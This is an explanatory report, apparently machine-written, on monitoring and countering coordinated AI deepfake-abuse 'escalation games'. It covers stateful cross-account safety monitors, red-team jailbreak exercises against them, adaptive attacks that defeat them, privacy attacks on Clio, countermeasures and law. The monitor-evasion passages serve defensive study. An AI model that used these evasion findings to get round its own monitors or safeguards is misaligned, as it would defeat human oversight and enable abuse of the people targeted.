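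According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the instructions to the model favour catching harm over avoiding false alarms. Running the tool twice on the same data also produces different clusters, so an apparent burst could come from the software grouping the data differently. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is and clusters to understand what those categories contain.

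### A monitor that acts on the next request

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a stateful monitor that can refuse a request because of what other accounts have done. It handles each request in six steps:

1. An ordinary safety monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
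2. Software converts the text into an embedding, *e*.
3. The software compares *e* with the centre *c*ⱼ of every existing cluster and picks the most similar one. If even that one isn't similar enough, the request starts a new cluster.
4. The cluster keeps a buffer of evidence from all accounts, without exact duplicates and with the most suspicious entries first.
5. The case goes to review if the highest scores in the buffer add up to more than a threshold and enough of them are suspicious individually. A request with a fairly high score of its own also goes to review.
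6. A second AI model reads the request alongside the most suspicious related entries and decides whether to allow it.

The fifth step lets several moderate scores count together. If the threshold were 1.8, for example, five requests scoring 0.4 each would reach it together. The design is also fast because it compares each new request with cluster centres instead of every earlier conversation. About 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay.

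The researchers tested the monitor on an attack in which one actor splits a hacking task across many accounts so that each piece looks harmless. They hid the attacks among recorded conversations with coding agents and web assistants, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
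|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | About 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Looking across accounts helped. To catch 85% of the campaigns in the larger test, the ordinary monitor had to disrupt about twice as many harmless conversations as the stateful one. The stateful monitor also acted sooner, after 25.4 harmful steps on the researchers' measure of slow detections, compared with 37.2 for an ordinary monitor that caught fewer campaigns.

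Even so, the monitor would refuse many innocent people. With 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 1.47% means refusals in about 400 harmless conversations. Most of the people refused would therefore be innocent even if the monitor caught every harmful conversation. On a real service, attacks would probably be far rarer than one conversation in a hundred, so the share of mistaken refusals would probably be higher.

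The most relevant result for escalation games came from a two-month exercise in which six people tried to beat the monitor, making more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user names. They tended to reuse variants of the same jailbreak even after switching names, so the second model could examine several versions together. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related evidence built up in other conversations, while more text in the same conversation helped only at first.

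People who copy a jailbreak from a forum should leave a similar trail, but six skilled testers switching names don't represent hundreds of strangers well. Attackers can also evade the monitor. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) re-tested the design in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*. The defence cut the success rates of two automated attacks from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%, but versions of the attacks adapted to it succeeded up to 100% of the time. The researchers also point out that once their version of the monitor blocks a cluster, it refuses every harmless request in that cluster.

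### One owner or many strangers

Brown and colleagues were looking for one actor behind many accounts. In an escalation game, many people each use their own account and may have no common plan. Parts of the researchers' monitor still apply, because it doesn't need to know who owns an account. Its second model looks for the steps of a hacking operation, but its instructions also tell it to refuse when several conversations show repeated harmful intent. That instruction fits an escalation game more closely, because each person's output is complete by itself rather than a step in a larger task.

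Other parts carry over badly. The buffer removes exact duplicates, so if 300 people paste the same prompt into new conversations, they may leave only one entry. This makes sense when the aim is to show the second model varied evidence, but it discards the number of people, which is the best measure of how far a template has spread. The clusters also form around the text of the request, so requests for swimsuit pictures of 300 different women could land in one cluster, while requests for one woman in swimwear, in costume and in a new pose could land in three. To detect pile-ons, a monitor would also have to group requests by target.

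Investigators also lose most of their usual evidence in an escalation game. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the Chinese firm Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by training its own models on Claude's answers. Every request contained the same prompt. Anthropic uses account metadata to link such accounts, tries to trace them to one organisation, and can require users to prove who they are. Most players in an escalation game are real people using their own accounts, so they would pass an identity check, and tracing them would lead to a message board that none of them owns.

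Prompts can still reveal a group when metadata can't. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) added simulated copying campaigns like Alibaba's to real chat traffic and tried to find them from the prompts alone. Monitors that checked one account at a time caught essentially none. Detectors that looked for accounts acting together caught the simplest campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks.

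But in those tests, 14% to 50% of the accounts were fake. When 2.5% or fewer were fake, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. A game with 300 players on a service with a million users would involve 0.03% of accounts. Its players would also write their own variations, whereas all the simulated accounts drew on the same kind of material.

### Why most alerts would be false

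Monitors that read one conversation at a time already raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare, and escalation games are probably rarer still. Suppose a company sorts its traffic into 100,000 clusters, and 20 of them are real escalation games. Its detector catches 90% of the games and wrongly flags 1% of the other clusters:

- Real games flagged: 20 × 90% = 18
- Other clusters flagged: 99,980 × 1% ≈ 1,000
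- Share of alerts that are real: 18 ÷ 1,018 ≈ 1.8%

A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each alert would need about 170 hours to find the 18 games. Catching the last two games would hardly change the percentage, but reducing false alarms would:

| Other clusters wrongly flagged | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 64% |

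A second model can remove most of the false alerts. If it kept 90% of the real games and let through 2% of the false alerts, reviewers would get about 16 real games and 20 false alerts. This works only if the two models make different mistakes.

The Delft study of Grok shows how much the base rate matters. Its AI model wrongly flagged about 2.3% of harmless conversations, more than twice the rate in the example, yet 58% of its alerts were correct. Abuse made up 3% of the conversations it checked, compared with 0.02% of the clusters in the example. Abuse is much easier to detect where it is common, and companies have the least excuse for missing it there.

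### Crowds that mean no harm

False alarms come mostly from ordinary people doing the same thing at once. Khilar calls this "benign coordination" and gives as examples students with the same homework deadline and company scripts that send similar prompts from several accounts. A harmful group can be detected only if it stands out more than the most distinctive harmless group that week. In one test, harmless groups running a set of maths questions from several accounts set off the alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as the copying campaigns did.

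The amount of harmless coordination also changes. By one of Khilar's measures, it roughly doubled between two periods of the same chat log, so a threshold that worked in one period may be wrong in a later one. Khilar advises companies to treat an alarm as a reason for human review. In early tests, nearly all the accounts that one detector flagged belonged to the campaign, but they were only 12% to 31% of its members. Banning them automatically would have left most of the members active.

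Combining signals should help distinguish harmless viral trends from escalation. Sudden growth, shared templates and shared links mostly show that something is popular, while retries after refusals and rising severity are better evidence of whether it is harmful. A craze for turning family photos into cartoons would show all the signs of popularity, but the AI would have little reason to refuse, and the cartoons wouldn't keep getting nastier. A company could require at least one signal of each kind before a person reviews the cluster.

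This rule depends on the classifiers that judge harm, and they make mistakes. Clio showed that Anthropic's safety classifiers had been flagging the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, so a popular fantasy game could look both coordinated and violent. A company also has to keep checking templates it has approved, as the photo-restoring prompt showed.

### Privacy

To compare accounts, a company has to keep records of what people asked for and let software search them. The daily contests on 4chan went on for weeks, so a monitor that deleted its records every night would have treated each round as new. Searching for pile-ons against private individuals is even more intrusive, because matching faces requires an index of people who may never have used the service, including those the company is trying to protect.

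Clio's research version limits the intrusion on privacy by showing analysts only clusters with a minimum number of accounts and conversations. Anthropic plans to raise those minimums substantially, which will protect small groups of innocent users but also hide small groups of abusers. Clio's safety version removes the minimums and lets authorised staff trace a cluster back to accounts, because otherwise they couldn't act against abusers.

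Summaries can leak private information as well. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio with artificial medical chats. The attack extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted chats, despite several layers of protection. Anthropic considers this kind of attack very impractical on the real system. It also asked outside testers to identify users in its published data, and they failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit assumed too weak an attacker.

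Differential privacy offers a stronger guarantee. It adds randomness to a calculation so that adding or removing one contribution can change the published result only slightly. *Urania* (2025) applies it to a system like Clio and describes clusters only with keywords that several conversations share. But a guarantee for each conversation is weaker than one for each person, because, as *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out, someone with many conversations can affect several of the published statistics.

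A company could use methods like these to detect that a new template is spreading without identifying who is using it. That may be enough to fix a filter, but it isn't enough to warn or ban anyone. Better mathematics won't remove this limit, because the privacy guarantee exists to stop people from tracing results back to individuals.

### Games that span several companies

Players can use more than one service, as those in the Taylor Swift contest did. If 300 people spread evenly over five services, each company sees only 60 accounts, so an alarm set at 100 would not go off at any of them.

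Companies sometimes share information about misuse. Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps that used Claude for conversations, another company's model for suggested replies and an image model for profile pictures. It passed the relevant details to the other providers. That worked because one operator ran the whole network, so Anthropic had a specific culprit to report. In a game, a company might have only a prompt to pass on and a vague suspicion that it was popular.

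Often the whole game is visible only in the thread where people post their results. Outsiders traced the Swift images that way, without access to any company's logs. Starting from such threads would also reduce false alerts. Suppose analysts collect templates from public boards and check only the 1,000 clusters that match one. If these include 10 of the 20 real games, the same detector flags nine of them along with about ten harmless clusters, so nearly half the alerts are real. However, the company would not check the other ten games, including any that players organise in private groups.

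## What countermeasures have done

Companies, site owners and governments have tried to interrupt these games at nearly every step of the loop, but researchers have measured only a few of the results. The clearest drop in abuse came on X in January 2026, when the company restricted Grok. In the best-studied case, a large deepfake site closed a week after the US House of Representatives passed a law against abusive images, and activity then rose on other sites.

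| Measure | Step it interrupts | How it should help | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking output | Prompting the model | Players have nothing to post | Harmless requests fail, and some players switch tools |
| Limiting rates or access | Prompting again | The group makes fewer attempts | Ordinary users hit the limit, and players open extra accounts |
| Hiding results | Showing peers the output | Players lose their audience | Outsiders can no longer count the abuse |
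| Removing threads, files and sites | Reacting and copying | Prompts and LoRAs stop circulating | Users regroup elsewhere |
| Banning leading participants | Setting targets and supplying pictures | Others lose a source of dares, skills and images | Banned users return under new names |
| Giving testers a lawful channel | Choosing the target | People who enjoy beating filters get credit without hurting anyone | Working techniques may leak |

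### Blocking output and limiting access

Blocking works best against plain requests, which were common on X. The share of revealing pictures there fell sharply around the time the company restricted Grok, although the Delft researchers still found abuse in February and March.

A cap on the number of attempts helps mainly before anyone has found a prompt that works. If 200 people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt, cutting them from five attempts to one lowers the chance that anyone succeeds from 63% to 18%. If someone then posts a prompt that works half the time, about 100 of the other 199 people will succeed on their single attempt, compared with 193 if they had five. The cap also frustrates people who need many attempts at a harmless request, such as writing a birthday card.

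When one tool becomes stricter, some users move to a looser one. López G. saw this in Graphika's March 2026 report on fake nudes of five women who competed in the Winter Olympics. 4chan users requested or shared LoRAs of four of the women. One file-sharing page offered LoRAs of three of the athletes and a Missouri news anchor. López G. attributes the change in methods partly to stronger moderation of mainstream models and partly to wider access to AI tools.

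This is good evidence that the community adapted, but it doesn't show how much abuse the stricter tools prevented. Graphika published no counts of images or users from before and after the change. If 1,000 people had been using commercial generators, an analyst would find threads where people shared LoRAs whether 50 of them switched or 950 did. The threads would be much busier in the second case, but without an earlier count, the analyst couldn't tell how many people had given up, because people who give up don't post about it. Some of those who switched would have done so anyway as the software became easier to use.

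### Hiding results from the audience

A platform could let people make pictures but keep them out of public threads. This would take away the audience and spare women from finding the pictures under their own posts. In January 2024, X tried a crude version of this by blocking searches for Taylor Swift's name, which hid the fakes from people searching for them but also hid everything else about her.

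There is little evidence on whether hiding results leads people to make fewer pictures. X's restrictions on Grok changed the price and the rules at the same time, so they can't show the effect of losing an audience. The very explicit pictures made on Grok's own website suggest that many people would carry on in private. Hiding results would probably weaken contests and public trends much more than it would reduce demand for the images.

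Hiding requests and pictures would also make the abuse harder to study. Reuters, AI Forensics and the Delft researchers could measure what Grok was doing on X because the requests and pictures were public. If a platform hides them, it should give researchers another way to check whether the measure worked, or nobody outside the company will know.

### Removing threads and shared files

Deleting a thread removes the dare, the praise and the shared prompts together. Deleting a LoRA may do more good than deleting a picture, because anyone who has the file can keep making new pictures of the same person. Neither step affects copies people have already saved.

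Posts on 4chan disappear within days even if nobody complains. The daily contests still lasted for weeks, so losing a thread evidently didn't stop the players from starting another. Removal requests are also less useful there, because a post may be gone before anyone handles the request, while outside archives keep a copy.

Search engines can also keep showing traces of deleted material. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found that manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, were online. For 26 members, search results still listed records from sites that had gone offline, for example because authorities had seized the domain. *Targeted and Ignored* recommends that search engines automatically drop every result from a seized domain, so that victims don't have to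 report each one.

### After MrDeepFakes closed

On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people online without their consent. President Trump had said he would sign it. MrDeepFakes, a large site for synthetic images of this kind, closed on 5 May and said that a critical service provider had permanently cut it off. It isn't clear whether the provider was reacting to the Act.

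In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, published in February 2026, Cuevas and Ribeiro treated the two events as one shock and examined activity on three other sites between November 2024 and September 2025. One was 4chan's Adult Requests board. They call the others Website A, a forum with a section for fakes, and Website B, an imageboard where users can tag pictures as AI-generated. They withheld the real names to avoid sending the sites more visitors.

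They used the synthetic-control method, which estimates what would have happened without the shock. For each section devoted to fakes, software builds a weighted average of other pornographic sections on the same site, choosing the weights so that the average follows the fakes section closely before the shock. If *Y*ₜ is the number of posts in the fakes section in week *t*, and *X*₁ₜ to *X*ₖₜ are the numbers in *k* comparison sections, the estimated effect in that week is:

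*gap*ₜ = *Y*ₜ − (*w*₁*X*₁ₜ + … + *w*ₖ*X*ₖₜ)

The weights *w* can't be negative, and they add up to one. On 4chan, the average gap after the House vote was 3,294 posts a week, a large increase for a board that averaged roughly 10,000 posts a week over the whole study.

The researchers checked whether a gap could be due to chance by repeating the calculation for each comparison section as if the shock had hit that section instead. They then ranked all the sections by how much worse the prediction became after the shock. The p-value is a section's rank divided by the number of sections.

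| Section and measure | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan Adult Requests, posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A fakes, posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A fakes, newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B "AI-generated", posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B "AI-generated", newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
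| Website B "Fakes", posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B "Celebrities", posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

In the 4chan test, the request board departed from its prediction more than any of the nine comparison boards did. This gives a p-value of 0.100, the lowest possible with only nine comparison boards. If nothing unusual had happened and all ten boards were equally likely to depart the most, the request board would still have had a one in ten chance of doing so. Reaching the usual cut-off of 0.05 would take at least 19 comparison boards.

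Cuevas and Ribeiro nevertheless mark the 4chan result as significant, because they count the lowest possible p-value as significant whatever its size. By that rule, a p-value of 0.5 could count as significant in a study with a single comparison board. The ranking also gives no margin of error for the 3,294, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The 4chan figure is best read as a sign that activity rose, which the results from Website A and Website B's AI section support more firmly.

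The reason activity rose is less clear. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, so the site was still recovering when the House voted, and users of the request board may have returned sooner than others. On Website A, activity began to diverge from the prediction in March, around a deadline under the UK's Online Safety Act and well before the vote. Better AI tools could also have raised activity in the sections for fakes without affecting ordinary pornography, and the method can't separate that effect from the effect of the shock.

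The extra posts on 4chan weren't all requests. The researchers read the text of 1,000 posts that opened threads and judged 86.1% of them to be requests for synthetic NCII, but only about one post in twelve opens a thread. The rest include pictures, comments and thanks.

Cuevas and Ribeiro mainly conclude that activity moved to other sites, but MrDeepFakes looks too small to explain the whole increase. They cite 48,734 posts there over seven years, an average of about 134 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that. MrDeepFakes may have been busier towards the end, and some of its users surely moved, but much of the increase probably came from people who had never posted there.

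Given the study's results, the vote and the closure together probably didn't cause a large, lasting fall in activity on the three sites. The results don't show whether enforcing the Act would cause one, because the researchers saw no sign that the sites were taking material down.

### Banning leading participants

Banning a person should help most when that person supplies much of the material or teaches others to make it. On 4chan's request board and in the Delft sample from X, small groups of heavy users accounted for about a fifth of the abuse.

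According to Fedorczyk in *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?*, X warned on 4 January 2026 that it would permanently suspend accounts that made illegal content. The Delft researchers began collecting data more than six weeks later, yet the nine busiest users in their sample averaged 34 cases each. Some of those pictures may not have been illegal, but X evidently wasn't stopping everyone who repeatedly used Grok this way.

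Bans are much less effective on 4chan, where most people post anonymously. Earlier studies that Cuevas and Ribeiro review found that some bans on whole communities reduced activity and toxicity on the site that imposed them, but in other cases members carried on elsewhere, often out of public view. MrDeepFakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes community in 2018.

### Giving testers a lawful channel

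Sanctioned competitions let people who mainly want to beat a safeguard do so legitimately and earn credit or money. They should appeal to people like the hobbyists whom Inie and colleagues interviewed, but they offer nothing to someone who wants a fake nude of a coworker. Thousands of people have entered, though the published results don't show whether any of them would otherwise have joined an abusive thread.

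Testers also need legal protection to check some safeguards safely. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) describes a test of ten nudify websites that used a realistic AI-made photo to avoid using a real person's picture without consent. None of the sites rejected the photo because of its content. Eight began generating a nude version without asking for payment, and six showed the result for free.

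The test shows that users face few barriers, but because the person in the photo didn't exist, it can't prove that the sites would treat a photo of a real person who hadn't consented the same way. The article therefore proposes a "safe-harbor" scheme in which testers could use donated photos of real people. Regulators could also demand to see in full how the sites process uploads. A safe harbor would need firm limits on who could test and what they could keep, because abusers would otherwise pose as testers.

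### The law in December 2026

The main laws address different parts of the problem, and they apply whether or not users are competing with each other.

| Law | What it addresses | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Single images | Platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours |
| EU AI Act ban | Tools | In force since 2 December |
| EU Digital Services Act | Systemic risk on very large platforms | Investigation of X and Grok undecided |
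| UK criminal law | Single images | Sharing is a crime, and the government said in January that it would bring a creation offence into force |
| UK Online Safety Act | Platforms' risks and their handling of illegal images | Regulator has fined 4chan and opened an investigation of X |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. It also requires platforms to remove them after a complaint. A removal deadline can limit how long a picture stays up, but only after somebody finds and reports it. If hundreds of people each post a different fake of one woman, she may have to find and report hundreds of pictures. Because the Act targets publication, it does little about pictures that people make and keep private.

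The new EU ban applies earlier, to the tools. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, it is illegal in the EU to sell, deploy or use AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers need adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they can put a system on the market. A general image generator with weak filters could therefore break the rule even if nobody advertises it for undressing people.

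The ban may not cover much of what people did with Grok, though. The wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) applies to realistic material that shows an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or "sexually explicit activities" without explicit consent. A picture of a stranger in a bikini doesn't obviously fit either description. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

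Enforcement had barely started when the ban took effect. On the first day, Mantzarlis found that nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites still opened in Germany and Italy. The ten sites drew 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found the same result, and that the tenth site was governed by Estonian law. The two counts probably aren't independent, because Benjamin Shultz, who co-wrote Mantzarlis's article, also works on this subject with Agora. One day is too short to judge a law, but many of these sites have had months to prepare and seem to rely mainly on a box that users tick to say they have consent.

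The Digital Services Act is the EU law that best fits what happened on X. It requires very large platforms to identify and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks that come from how the whole service works. These could include a chatbot that posts edited photos under strangers' posts. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system.

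The Commission has fined X under this law before, but not over Grok. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025, after a two-year investigation, for breaches that included its deceptive blue checkmarks. X is challenging the fine in court with the US government's support. If the Grok case also takes two years, a decision will come well after most of the pictures have done their harm.

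UK law applies to users as well as platforms. Since 2023, the Online Safety Act has made it a crime to share intimate images, including fakes, without consent. A newer offence covers people who create sexually explicit deepfakes or, as Fedorczyk describes it, "seek to create" them. It could therefore apply to someone who requests one on a forum, even if nobody answers, but police would first have to identify an anonymous requester.

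The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026. It can impose large fines and, if a company keeps breaking the rules, ask a court to restrict access to the service. Ofcom (2026) warned companies in September that they had only weeks left to bring in measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes. In October it published an update on the Grok case, *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026). Ofcom has also fined 4chan, which disputes the regulator's authority over it.

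### Do restrictions feed the contest?

Indirect evidence suggests that restrictions reduce these games among all but a small group of skilled players. For that group, restrictions could plausibly make the games worse, as some 4chan users treated every new filter as a challenge.

When X restricted Grok, the share of revealing pictures fell. Most people the Delft researchers linked to abuse appeared only once in their sample, so many of them were probably casual users who wouldn't take the time to install an image model. On 4chan, where people ask for someone to make a picture for them, about one request in five gets an answer. Moving abuse from one-line replies on X to a request forum should therefore greatly reduce the number of pictures, unless far more people start asking.

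Cuevas and Ribeiro are more pessimistic. They doubt that pushing abusive images into places like the dark web would deter many people, because illegal markets there have kept growing even though they are hard to find and use. But someone who asks Grok for a bikini edit because a stranger just did may be less willing to learn how to use such places than someone who wants to buy drugs.

Friction can also make a thread look worse while it reduces the total harm. Take the earlier example of 1,000 people who each make one request, rated for severity from 1 to 10. Suppose a restriction drives away 95% of those who make the mildest requests and half of the next group, but none of the rest:

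| Level of request | People before | People after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 45 |
| 4 | 90 | 45 |
| 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 |
| Average level | 1.33 | 2.98 |

The number of requests falls by 90%, but the average request is more than twice as severe, even though nobody has changed what they ask for. A reporter who visited the thread before and after might reasonably think the restriction had provoked people. Only following the same users over time would show whether it had provoked them.

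Restricting commercial tools will probably help less as local tools improve and forum users share more guides and finished LoRAs, which save newcomers much of the work.
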